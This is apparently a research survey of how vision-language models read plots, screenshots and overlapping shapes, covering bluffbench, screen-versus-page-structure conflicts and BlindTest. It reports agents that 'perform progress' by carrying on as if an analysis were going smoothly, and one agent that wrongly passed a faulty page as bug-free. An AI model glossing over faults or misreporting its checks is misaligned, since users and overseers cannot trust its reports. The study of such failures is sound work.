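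Accuracy rose to about 40% with longer reasoning, then fell as the reasoning grew longer still. The share of familiar answers kept falling, so the extra errors were of other kinds. Tools that let o4-mini crop and zoom raised its score only from 23.18% to 25.08%, and it used them on fewer than a third of the questions.

Human participants also made mistakes, but they scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit, well above the models. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Grok 4, date from the summer of 2025, so the model scores describe an earlier generation.

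A model's expectation can also come from the image itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models had no outside knowledge of these grids, yet 43.45% of their answers fit the pattern of the surrounding cells. A chart could cause the same mistake if 29 of its bars follow a smooth curve and one does not.

### The rise from 9% to 73%

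Newer models did what the remedies had not. Posit's June 2026 newsletter lists each model that set a new record on the altered famous datasets:

| Model | Released | Score | Equivalent out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% | 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | March 2026 | 39% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% | 22 |
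| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% | 24 |

Every score matches a whole number of correct responses out of 33, the number of responses in the original design. If Posit kept that design, Claude Fable 5 beat Gemini 3.5 Flash by only two responses, which is too few to rank them. Scores also probably vary slightly between runs, since Posit's chart of the November results shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 below 10%. But a rise from 3 correct responses to 24 is far too large to be noise.

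The 73% probably understates what Claude Fable 5 can do. When Anthropic's safety classifiers associate a request with biology or certain other subjects, Anthropic automatically passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Almost all of the failures came from samples rerouted in this way. Posit calls a score in the 70s "meaningfully sub-human", but it hasn't measured a human score and only estimates that any data scientist would get close to 100%.

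Gemini 3 Pro often invented data and plotted that instead of the dataset it had received, so Altman and Couch do not treat its results as a measure of how well it reads plots.

Posit gives several reasons to interpret the rise cautiously. In the test, the models have no system prompt by default and interpret the plot immediately after drawing it, whereas a working agent can have tens of thousands of tokens of instructions and may draw a plot hundreds of turns into a conversation. Newer models may also have been trained on the test and articles about it, and could then recognise the trick.

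Posit has also run the test with its own Posit Assistant. On the invented datasets, the assistant scored higher than the minimal setup when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8, and about the same when both used Claude Haiku 4.5. Posit attributes the gain to the assistant's prompts but does not know which part of them is responsible. It says the assistant also beat another popular coding agent. Posit sells the assistant, and the comparison is difficult for others to check because Posit has not published the software that assembles the prompts.

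### Subtle faults in a working session

In July 2026, Altman and Couch (2026) presented a successor, bluffbench2, in *AI Newsletter*. They first tried the old trick in longer and more realistic conversations, but it mostly no longer fooled current models. They then reversed the trick by having the model alter the data itself and returning a plot that showed the original relationship. The models reliably remarked that the plot looked as if nobody had altered the data. Memorising the published test would not have helped much with this reversed version, so the improvement seems to be real.

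The new test therefore uses no trick. An agent works in an R session, where it can run any code. The user first asks for a few unrelated tables and plots, and the messages contain automatic reminders like those commercial coding agents insert. Then the user asks for a plot that happens to show a fault in the data, such as a stuck sensor, swapped columns or mixed units.

In one example, the user asks for a plot of body mass index against cholesterol. One study site had missing cholesterol values, and somebody filled them in from a fitted line. About thirty points therefore lie exactly on a straight line inside a noisy cloud, which an attentive analyst would question.

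The agent gets a full point if it mentions the fault in its response to the plot, and half a point if it mentions it only after the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?" Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest scores, 16%. No OpenAI model scored above 10%.

Because of the half points, a score of 16% means that an agent mentioned the fault in somewhere between 16% of sessions, if it always did so at once, and 32%, if it always needed the second question. So in at least 68% of sessions, even the best agents still had not mentioned the fault after the user asked them to describe the plot.

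This time Posit concludes that models are willing to report the faults they can see, but can't see the subtler ones. An earlier version of the cholesterol plot had about fifty points on the line instead of thirty, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently reported them. Models generally mentioned faults once they were a little more visible.

That reading is reasonable, and the failures after the second question support it, but a model might also detect a faint line of points and treat it as too minor to mention, while it would mention a denser one. Posit itself says the test also measures a tendency to "perform progress", meaning to carry on as if the analysis were going smoothly. Asking a fresh copy of the model whether any points in the image lie on a straight line would help distinguish the two explanations. If it answered yes for the plots with the fault and no for similar plots without it, poor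 vision would not be the cause.

The agents also made the plots harder to read by sometimes adding a fitted line with a shaded band, without being asked. Altman and Couch report that in plots with such a line, Claude Fable 5 caught none of the faults, down from about a quarter, and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught under a tenth, also down from about a quarter. Nearly every other model did worse too.

A fitted line can cover the points that reveal the fault, as it might in the cholesterol plot, and it draws attention to the overall trend. However, the agents chose which plots to add lines to, and they may have chosen more of the plots whose faults were already hard to detect, so the comparison does not establish how much of the drop the lines caused. Drawing every plot with and without a fitted line would measure their effect. Meanwhile, plotting the raw points first takes little effort, and Posit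 recommends it as general good practice.

Posit does not appear to have published bluffbench2 scores for newer models since July. The closest recent results are from Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test in which models answer questions about scientific images and can use code and image-inspection tools. In November 2026 the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of the 161 questions (64%) correctly in all three attempts. More inspection did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% compared with 59%. Scientific images remain difficult for current models, but total scores do not separate errors caused by expectation from errors caused by misreading.

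## What does an agent believe when the screen and the page's code disagree?

When a screenshot contradicts the text description of the same page, vision-language models often report the text, even when they can read the screenshot. In a July 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing one value in the page structure of real websites. Seven models read 85 to 93% of the values correctly from the screenshots alone. When they also received the altered structure, they gave the false value for 30 to 75% of the items they had read correctly, depending on the model.

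In bluffbench, the misleading expectation came from training. Here the wrong answer is in the model's context, as the outdated 38 was in the ticket dashboard example, so a tester can edit or delete it and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Changing one source at a time

The benchmark has 735 items. Each pairs a real screenshot with the page structure and asks about one detail, such as the text of a highlighted control. In one item the control reads "Reservations" on the screen. The researchers replace its text in the structure with "Budget Truck", a string from elsewhere on the same page, and leave the screenshot alone. They can also present the item in other ways:

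| Condition | Screenshot | Page structure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Reservations | Reservations | Whether the model can do the item at all |
| Structure swap | Reservations | Budget Truck | Which source the answer follows |
| Pixel swap | Budget Truck | Reservations | Whether the answer changes with the picture |
| Re-render | Reservations, redrawn | Reservations | Whether redrawing alone causes errors |
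| Pixels only | Reservations | withheld | Whether the model can read the screen |
| Structure only | withheld | present | Whether the model can read the structure |
| No evidence | control covered up | withheld | The model's prior |

The agreement condition is the control item and the structure swap is the conflict item. Only the structure differs between them, so if a model answers "Reservations" to one and "Budget Truck" to the other, the structure caused the change.

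The model chooses from a shuffled list of answers, and a program compares its choice with the correct string. The researchers edited 230 items to make the structure and the screen disagree: 120 about text on web pages, 50 about controls on phone screens and 60 about desktop toolbars. Another 475 are candidates for natural conflicts, where the two may disagree without any editing. The last 30 are ordinary visible phone elements, used to check perception.

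### The Perception-Fusion Gap

A model that gives the false value might have been unable to read the screenshot, in which case using the text would be sensible. Zhang and colleagues therefore count only the items that the model reads correctly from pixels alone. The Perception-Fusion Gap is

items read correctly from pixels alone and answered with the structure's value in the conflict / items read correctly from pixels alone

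Suppose a model reads ten dashboard tiles from screenshots alone and gets nine right. A tester then adds page structure with a false number for every tile, and the model gives the false number for five of them, four that it had read correctly and the one it had misread. Its gap counts only the nine tiles it had read correctly, so it is 4/9, or 44%. Its overall rate of following the structure is 5/10, or 50%, but that includes the tile it had already misread.

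These are the results for the 120 web-text items:

| Model | Correct from pixels alone | Followed false structure, all items | Perception-Fusion Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 30% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 90% | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 71% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 75% |

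Lucky guesses account for a little of the gap. With two options, a model that guesses on the items it can't read gets half of them right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy of 86% could mean that it read 72% of the items and guessed correctly on another 14%. Even if it then followed the structure on all of those correctly guessed items, its gap on the items it had actually read would still be about 16%. The correction matters less for the other models.

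A model could also pass the pixels-only check without reading the control, for example by inferring what it should say from the rest of the page. To rule this out, a further test gave the four open models only a tight crop of the control. They answered 91 to 93% of these items correctly. When the gap was recomputed on only the items each model had read correctly from the crop, it changed by at most 6 percentage points, and it clearly rose for two of the four models. Most of these errors therefore meet the first condition for a source error, which is that the model can read the image.

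### Is following the text a mistake?

The other condition is that the question is about the image. The standard prompt didn't tell the models which source to trust, and there are good reasons to trust page text. Suppose a model reads 90% of values correctly from screenshots, and the text matches the screen 99% of the time. When the model's reading and the text disagree, either the model has misread the screen (10% × 99% = 9.9% of all cases) or the text is wrong (90% × 1% = 0.9%). The text is then right eleven times as often as the reading. For a stock ticker whose stored text is out of date half the time, those figures become 5% and 45%, so the reading is right nine times as often as the text. *StateAct* (2026) argues on related grounds that agents should generally query a program's state before looking at its pixels, except in tasks about what is rendered, such as a chart's appearance.

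The models rely more on the page's structure when the screen is hard to read. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the target until it was illegible, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 54% right from the picture alone, which is about chance, and 95% with a correct structure. With a false structure and a blurred target, it repeated the false value 84% of the time, much more than when the screen was legible. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside user interfaces. As the experimenters degraded either the image or the text, four small open models shifted gradually toward the answer given by the other, although the balance differed between models and datasets.

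GPT-5.4's answers also depended heavily on the prompt:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Followed false structure on web text |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 55% |
| The image placed first | 24% |
| A cue that the structure may be stale | 8% |
| An instruction that the screenshot is authoritative | 10% |
| The structure without the false value | 14% |
| No screenshot | 94% |

Instructing GPT-5.4 to treat the screenshot as authoritative cut its Perception-Fusion Gap from 51% to 5%. So the model could nearly always report what the screen showed when told to rely on it. Some of its errors under the neutral prompt may have been reasonable guesses about which source to use.

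Order effects also suggest that models have no fixed preference for text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave models evidence that contradicted what they had learned in training, as either text or an image. The models often favoured the image, and when text and image supported different answers, changing their order could change which one a model followed.

Two human annotators received the screenshot and the false structure for 120 of the edited web, phone and desktop items, and followed the structure on only 3%. On the 40 web-text items, they followed it on 5%, compared with 41 to 79% for the models on the full web-text set. However, the annotators were told to pick the value on the screen and could say that they couldn't tell. If their instructions were more explicit than the models' neutral prompt, part of the difference comes from the wording.

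### Tickers, clocks and elements that are not there

Tests on edited pages don't show how often real pages mislead a model. Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on 38 live websites and collected 225 elements whose text in the DOM differed from the text on the screen. Some had a descriptive label for screen readers or a tooltip title that did not match the visible words. Others were tickers, clocks and counters that had changed between the DOM capture and the screenshot, as the ticket tile did at 9:02.

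The researchers scored the 182 items on which their annotators agreed about what the screen showed. They also tested phone screens from an older collection, Rico, whose structure sometimes lists elements that do not appear. Of 250 candidates, two people agreed that 114 were truly absent, and the models had to say whether each element was visible. The rates at which the four open models followed the structure were:

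| Model | Outdated tickers, clocks and counters | Descriptive labels and titles | Absent phone elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% | 2–3% | 99% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 45% | 2–8% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 76% | 1–2% | 19% |
| InternVL3-8B | 88% | 2–5% | 94% |

The first two columns of figures differ widely, perhaps because an outdated price is a plausible answer to "what does the ticker show?", whereas a label such as "Open the shopping basket" is recognisably a description of a button that reads "Basket". Another, simpler reason may be that markup normally contains an element's visible text as well as its label. Unless the researchers removed that text, the markup for items like the button contained both the right answer and the wrong one.

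The outdated values are the most important case for dashboards, but there are only 42 of them, from 11 sites. The 95% confidence interval extends down to 25% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 75% for InternVL3-8B. The models also had no way to know that the screenshot was the newer capture. An agent's developer would know which capture is newer and could timestamp each observation. GPT-5.4's result with the staleness cue suggests that this would help.

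The researchers also compared their edits with the natural conflicts. On five measures of how much two strings differ, 93 to 100% of the edited pairs fell within the normal range, which shows that the edits were not unusually crude. But 160 of the 225 natural pairs are labels and titles, which hardly misled the models, so the comparison doesn't show that the edited items resemble the natural conflicts that did mislead them.

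The pixels-only check is less convincing for the absent phone elements. Given only the screenshot, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised just 45% of them as absent, so many of its errors could be misperception. InternVL3-8B recognised 77%, but changed its answer on 93% of those when it received the structure. Qwen3-VL-30B recognised 75% and changed its answer on only 2% of those, although it was among the models most easily misled by false text.

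The structure underlying a screen often lists too many elements. CLAY, an earlier annotation project, found that 37.4% of Rico's screens had at least one listed element with no valid counterpart on the screen. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a related fault in accessibility trees, which list the contents of a pop-up alongside the page behind it, so an agent may choose a button that the pop-up is blocking. *Tactile* (2026) warns that real applications often expose incomplete, stale or misleading trees, but still recommends that agents use them, with vision as a fallback.

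### Icons

False structure had much less influence on questions about icons. In the 50 edited phone items, the screenshot shows an icon, image or switch, but the structure describes it as a text label. Five of the seven models followed the screenshot on 80 to 98% of these items, while GPT-5.4 nano did so on 42% and OS-Atlas-7B on 40%.

The desktop items ask whether a toolbar button is an icon or a text label. The models followed the screenshot on 2% to 77% of these items, but many of the buttons have both an icon and a caption, so the correct answer is debatable. On the 46 items that both annotators confirmed, GPT-5.4's rate of following the structure dropped from 32% to 13%, and GPT-4o's dropped from 23% to 4%. The rates for GPT-5.4 nano and OS-Atlas-7B stayed at 94% or higher.

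OS-Atlas was trained to operate interfaces through lists of their elements, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training "teaches it to trust structure". That is plausible, but a proper test would compare OS-Atlas with Qwen2-VL-7B, the model it was built from, on the same items.

### Deleting only the false value

To find out which part of the structure causes the error, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the conflict items where it had followed the structure. They set the vectors of the false value's tokens to zero and left the rest of the structure in place. On web text, this changed the answer to the one on the screen in 63% of cases. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen structure tokens did so in 3%, and zeroing a different span of the same length did so in 2%.

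A single copied string therefore causes most of this model's errors on web text. Deleting the false value changed 56% of OS-Atlas-7B's answers but only 30% of InternVL3-8B's, while deleting random tokens changed 5% and 8%. Some answers may stay wrong partly because the false value comes from elsewhere on the page, so the model can still see it in the screenshot or another part of the structure. On the desktop items, deleting the false value changed only 5% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, hardly more than random deletion did, so no single string explains those errors.

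The researchers also report that the image tokens had about as much influence on answers that followed the structure as on answers that followed the screen. They infer that the model processes the picture and then overrides it. Their gradient-based measure shows that slightly changing the image tokens would change the model's scores for its answers, but not that the model had read the right value. The crop test is better evidence for that.

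### From a wrong answer to a wrong click

An agent that misreports a label may then click the wrong element. Zhang and colleagues tested this in AndroidWorld, an emulated phone, and MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks. The agent received a screenshot and a numbered list of the elements in it, with each element's text and coordinates, and had to give the number of the element with a certain label. In the conflict condition, the researchers swapped, in the list only, the target's text with that of one other element.

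Three open models chose the falsely named element in 80 to 100% of these conflicts between the screen and the page's code. Their overall error rate was 91 to 100%, compared with at most 5% without the swap. The researchers carried out some of the phone clicks, and 25 of the 36 they could check led to the wrong page.

These rates depend both on what the model took the screen to show and on whether it could select the matching element. A model that trusts the screenshot must locate the button in it, find the list entry with matching coordinates, and give that entry's number even though its text is wrong. GPT-5.4's results on a similar task show how hard this is. It never clicked the right element. It clicked the wrong one 65% of the time when its stated answer followed the false structure, and 26% of the time when its answer followed the screen. In all other cases, it reported that it couldn't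 find the target.

The way an agent specifies its target makes a large difference. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 256 phone items:

| How the agent specifies its target | Wrong without conflict | Followed false text in the conflict | Wrong in the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 43% | 11% | 50% |
| Element ID | 12% | 64% | 84% |
| Number in the list | 4% | 90% | 95% |
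| Text label | 2% | 98% | 100% |

An agent that answers "element 7" has to choose an entry from the list, so false text in the list affects it directly. Answering with coordinates lets an agent point at what it sees, but this model missed 43% of its targets even when nothing was wrong. UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, which were trained to give coordinates, did better. On the web tasks, they followed the false text on only 3 to 4% of items and clicked wrongly on 5 to 11%.

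An agent that clicks by coordinates can still act on elements that exist only in the page's structure. When the researchers added an entry for a button that was nowhere on the screen and asked the agent to click it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B in coordinate mode did so 84% of the time. It may have copied the coordinates from that entry.

### One wrong click at the start

The researchers then ran each of three open models on 62 MiniWoB++ episodes of up to six clicks. With correct text throughout, the models completed 77 to 86% of the episodes. In the test condition, the researchers swapped the texts only for the first click. Every later observation was correct, so an attentive agent might notice its mistake.

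After a misled first click, the models recovered 41 to 63% of the time on tasks that normally took one click, but at most 3% of the time on tasks that normally took two or more.

These agents may have failed to correct themselves only because the tasks didn't allow it. The episodes came from only four types of task, and nearly half involved pressing buttons in a given order. If pressing the wrong button ends such a task or makes it impossible to complete, correct information afterwards doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues describe the mechanism as committing to a branch that cannot be undone. Mistakes on a dashboard are often easier to undo, because an agent that opens the wrong tab can usually go back.

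### Four arms, from no defence to a second look

The same study compared three defences with an undefended baseline, using the same click tasks and four open models. The mildest defence was a sentence in the prompt telling the model to prioritise the pixels. The certificate check cropped the element the agent had chosen, asked the model whether the crop showed the goal, and refused to click if it didn't. The consistency gate made the same check, but if the crop didn't show the goal, it searched the other elements for one whose pixels did.

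| Arm (web tasks with swapped text) | Clicked the falsely named element | Failed to click the right one | Extra model queries per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93–98% | 96–100% | 0 |
| Instruction to trust pixels | 92–97% | 95–100% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 22–38% | 96–100% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 56–75% | 1.8–2.0 |

The instruction had almost no effect, although a similar one had nearly closed GPT-5.4's gap on the reading task. The paper attributes this to the action format, which forces the model back to the corrupted list. This explanation fits the coordinate results, but the two tests also used different models, and small open models may follow such an instruction less well than GPT-5.4 does. Testing GPT-5.4 with the instruction on the click task would help separate the two explanations.

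The certificate check prevented most wrong clicks by refusing 59 to 77% of clicks where the screen and the code disagreed, so the agent completed no more tasks than before. Refusing is clearly better than a wrong click on a payment button, but it leaves a user who asked about a dashboard without an answer. The check also blocks correct clicks. On the phone tasks, it raised the error rate to as much as 48% when there was no conflict.

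The gate was the only defence that helped agents complete the tasks, and it still failed on more than half of them. It was weaker on the crowded phone screens, where Qwen3-VL-30B clicked the falsely named element 61% of the time with the gate and 66% without it. The models also needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per click on those screens. The gate crops using the coordinates in the list, so it offers no protection if those are wrong.

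### When the page text gives the answer away, or is missing

Correct page text can also hide an agent's failure to use the picture. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, built an online survey in which some questions asked respondents to choose the correct one of two images. They gave it to agents based on three small language models that can't process images. The agents answered most of the image questions correctly and passed the survey's attention checks in every run, because the images' file names and alternative text (the description meant for screen readers) indicated what was in them.

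When the researchers replaced these descriptions with meaningless tokens, the agents still finished the survey, but their accuracy on the image questions fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. Three vision-language models also took the survey with screenshots. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed it, and it lost much less accuracy without the descriptions than the text-only models did. Panda and colleagues removed the descriptions but never falsified them, so their results do not show whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have followed a file name that contradicted the picture.

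Many applications provide no description for an agent to rely on. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 17.4 million elements in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. About 2 million of these needed a description by the paper's rules, mainly because they were images or controls with no text of their own. Of the elements that needed a description, 17.74% had one in Rico, from 2017, and 57.27% had one in AndroidControl, from 2024. The two collections include different apps and their creators captured the screens differently, so the figures don't show how much app developers improved over those seven years.

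Input controls such as text fields, checkboxes and switches had the lowest coverage, at 2.20% in Rico and 27.21% in AndroidControl. Useless placeholders, such as "image" or a bare number, made up 10.25% of the descriptions in Rico and 1.95% in AndroidControl. All the coverage figures are lower bounds, because the trees don't mark which images are decorative and therefore need no description.

Benchmarks built from recordings of people carrying out tasks may somewhat understate how often an agent needs to recognise an icon that has no description. In AndroidControl, a dataset of such recordings, the tappable graphics without text that people tapped had descriptions 9 percentage points more often than the others on the same screens.

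### What is known about later models

The strongest model in the study by Zhang and colleagues is GPT-5.4. They tested it and two other OpenAI models in June 2026 on the benchmark's original 310 items. The four open models are small, with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Size alone did not solve the problem. Qwen3-VL-30B was far better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B at noticing absent elements but far worse on false text. The two models also belong to different generations, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

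No similar conflict test appears to exist yet for newer models. Recent benchmarks instead compare agents' performance with and without page structure that is normally correct. In *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents operated web components such as date pickers and sliders. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks with a screenshot and the accessibility tree, but only 48.9% with the screenshot alone. GPT-5.4 did slightly better without the tree (83.8%) than with it (81.5%), but on moderately cluttered pages it scored 82.3% with the tree and 72.6% without. The action format may explain part of these differences, because agents with the tree chose elements by ID and the others had to give coordinates.

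In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) added the accessibility tree to screenshots of engineering software. Kimi K3 improved, GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed and Gemini 3.7 Flash got worse, while the cost rose by 51 to 148%. The newer models therefore do not all benefit from page structure, but the result is little evidence of which source they would follow if the screenshot and the tree disagreed.

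The largest recent comparison, *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), did not test such disagreements. It tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on 300 long tasks across six platforms, using only screenshots because accessibility trees can be incomplete or unavailable. Its software can also supply the tree with the screenshot, so researchers could use it to test what these models do when the two conflict.

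The evidence so far consists of individual cases. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) describes one in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to check a web page with a countdown made of flipping cards. A missing style rule caused parts of two digits to appear at once in each position. The agent read the page text, found eight digit fragments instead of four, concluded that the cards were mid-flip, and passed the page as bug-free. The text was accurate, and a screenshot taken after the cards stopped flipping would have shown the malformed digits.

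*WebFovea* (2026) describes a web agent that reads each value from the screenshot and may use page text only to verify it. Some websites store unusual characters that a custom font displays as ordinary digits, so the page text and the screen disagree by design. The agent's text tool replaces these characters with question marks. On one site, the unusual characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they contained the number the agent needed.

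## Can models tell whether drawn shapes overlap, cross or hide one another?

Page text rarely records whether two labels collide or one element covers another, so an agent usually has to judge this from the picture. In 2024, the leading vision-language models often misjudged this even for plain circles and lines. Models from 2025 did better. There is less evidence about the newest models, but small open ones still score close to chance at identifying which of two overlapping chart elements is in front.

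### BlindTest

The best-known test of this ability is BlindTest. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seven tasks with simple shapes:

| Task | Random guessing | Average of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often two lines cross (0, 1 or 2 times) | 33% | 57% | 75% |
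| Say whether two circles overlap or touch | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count interlocking circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count interlocking pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count squares nested inside one another | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations on a map | 33% | 49% | 58% |

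(Circles and pentagons belong to the same task but have separate scores.)

The average of all the rows is 58%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, with 78%, and the researchers expect people to score 100%.

In the line task, each line passed through three points at random heights, one each at the left edge, middle and right edge of the image. The models made more mistakes when the two lines were close together.

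In the circle task, the distance between the circles' edges took 16 values, from an overlap of a quarter of the diameter to a gap of half the diameter. Ten of these values leave a gap, so a model that always answered "no" would be right at least 62.5% of the time. GPT-4o's score of 76% is therefore less impressive than a comparison with random guessing (50%) suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "no" when the circles were close together.

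Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested whether overlap caused the errors in the counting task by moving the shapes apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors had a different cause. When it miscounted the circles in an image with more than five, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time, and it struggled to count larger numbers of circles even when they were far apart. The researchers attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has five interlocking rings. The model relied on prior knowledge, as other models did when they counted three stripes on an altered Adidas logo.

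Longer reasoning did not help. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 73% on BlindTest, and the version that reasons before answering averaged 72%.

### Scores since 2024

Kim, Shimose and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration*, tested two models from 2025 on four of the BlindTest tasks, along with GPT-4o:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
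| Line crossings | 8.2% | 73.0% | 66.3% |
| Circled letter | 61.1% | 78.8% | 76.1% |
| Paths on a map | 49.6% | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| Interlocking shapes | 36.4% | 50.4% | 65.1% |
| Average | 38.8% | 65.6% | 66.8% |

The newer models beat GPT-4o by 27 to 28 points on average, although Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with its reasoning switched off. These scores are not comparable with those from the 2024 study, where GPT-4o got 42% on line crossings. Here it got 8%, far below the 33% it could get by guessing, so the prompt or the scoring probably differed substantially.

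The models can also do better than the plain test suggests. Kim and colleagues used an automated search to find changes to the images and prompts that would help each model, such as adding solved examples. These changes raised the three averages by 7 to 24 points.

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) tests later models on a broader range of visual weaknesses. On three of its scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 21 to 31 points, and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5 by 13 to 19. The 58% average from 2024 is clearly out of date, but it is harder to say how well the strongest models of late 2026 judge overlaps, because the newer scores are not specific to overlapping shapes.

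### A gap of two pixels

Two circles with a radius of 20 pixels overlap if their centres are less than 40 pixels apart. If the centres are 42 pixels apart, the gap between the circles is 2 pixels wide at its narrowest point. For a vision encoder with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, that gap is an eighth of a patch wide.

The encoder receives all 256 pixels of the patch, not just their average colour, so it can learn to detect a 2-pixel gap between the circles if its training rewards it for doing so. Suppose the circles are black, lie side by side and touch in the middle of a patch. Moving them 2 pixels apart adds 2 white pixels to each of the patch's 16 rows, which changes 32 of its 256 pixels.

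Resizing does more damage. If a 4K screen capture containing the circles is shrunk from 3840 to 1456 pixels wide, as in Anthropic's standard tier, the gap shrinks from 2 pixels to 0.76. No pixel at the narrowest point can then be fully white, so the gap between the black circles turns grey there.

Patch size and resizing don't explain all the errors in BlindTest. GPT-4o sometimes failed even when the gap was half a circle's diameter, which is 27 pixels for the smallest circles in the smallest images and so wider than a 16-pixel patch. The models also did about equally well on images 384, 769 and 1,155 pixels wide. If patch size were the main limit, they should have done better on the larger images, where the same gap covers up to three times as many pixels, unless the companies' software shrank those images first. In two small open models, a simple classifier could recover the answer from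 the encoder's output, which suggests that at least some of the errors arise after the encoder.

### Naming and measuring

Models show a similar weakness on tests designed for people. In late 2024, researchers gave 51 vision tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the tests, 29 came from clinical batteries and 22 were based on psychology experiments. The models did as well as healthy adults, or slightly better, at recognising objects from outlines, silhouettes and different viewpoints. They did much worse at simple comparisons of position, size, length and orientation.

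Clinicians regard a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a sign of impairment. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored that low on 18 of the 50 tests that allowed this comparison, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16.

The answer format may explain part of this pattern, because models mostly had to name something in the object recognition tests and choose between images in the others. Some tests also had only five questions. But the format stayed the same in one comparison, where models had to name letters and shapes that were either separate or overlapping. They were as accurate as people when the letters and shapes were separate and considerably less accurate when the same ones overlapped, so the overlap itself must have made the task harder.

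These models are two years old, but the results show that a model's skill at one visual task doesn't reliably predict its skill at another. A model might correctly identify a line chart of open and closed tickets and read its title and legend, but miscount how often the two lines cross.

### Which part of a chart is in front?

In charts, one element often hides part of another. *Charts Are Beyond Pixels*, from September 2026, includes a test of whether models can tell which element is in front. The researchers generated the charts from code, so they knew the order in which the software drew the elements. They used a pair only if the overlap covered at least 80 pixels and at least 1.5% of the smaller element.

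The full test has 727 multiple-choice questions. In 316, the model has to identify an element's role, for example whether it represents data or belongs to an axis. In another 315, it has to match elements, such as a bar and its legend entry. In the remaining 96, it has to say which of two overlapping elements is in front.

Seven open models scored 80 to 94% on roles and 76 to 97% on matching. They did far worse on the questions about which element is in front, where random guessing gives 50%:

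| Model | With the chart | Without the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 64.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 61.5% | 36.5% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 61.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.4% | 46.9% |
| InternVL3-14B | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 56.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.0% | 47.9% |

On 96 questions, a model that guessed at random would usually score between about 40 and 60%. Only three of the seven models scored above that range with the chart, and none by much. Larger size did not help, since the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered three fewer questions correctly than the 2-billion-parameter one.

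The second column shows scores from a control in which the researchers repeated all 727 questions without images. The highest score in the table, 67.7%, came from a model answering without a chart. That is unlikely to be luck, so the wording or the order of the options probably influenced its answers. On average, the models scored 59% with the chart and 49% without it, which suggests that they got a little useful information from the chart.

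The control gives a different result for matching questions. Qwen3.5-27B answered 97% of them correctly with the chart and 72% without it, so it used the chart for at least some of them, although many could be guessed.

Some of the questions about which element is in front may be hard for people too. They cover overlapping areas, radar charts, bubbles, scatter points and three-dimensional bars. If two fills are each 50% opaque on a white background, the colour where they overlap is 50% the front colour, 25% the back colour and 25% white, so a slight difference in tint shows which is in front. Testing people on the same 96 questions would show how much of the difficulty comes from the charts rather than the models.

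The results also provide little evidence about the strongest models. All seven models tested are open, have at most 27 billion parameters, and were limited to 32 tokens per answer, which leaves almost no room for reasoning.

### Defects on application screens

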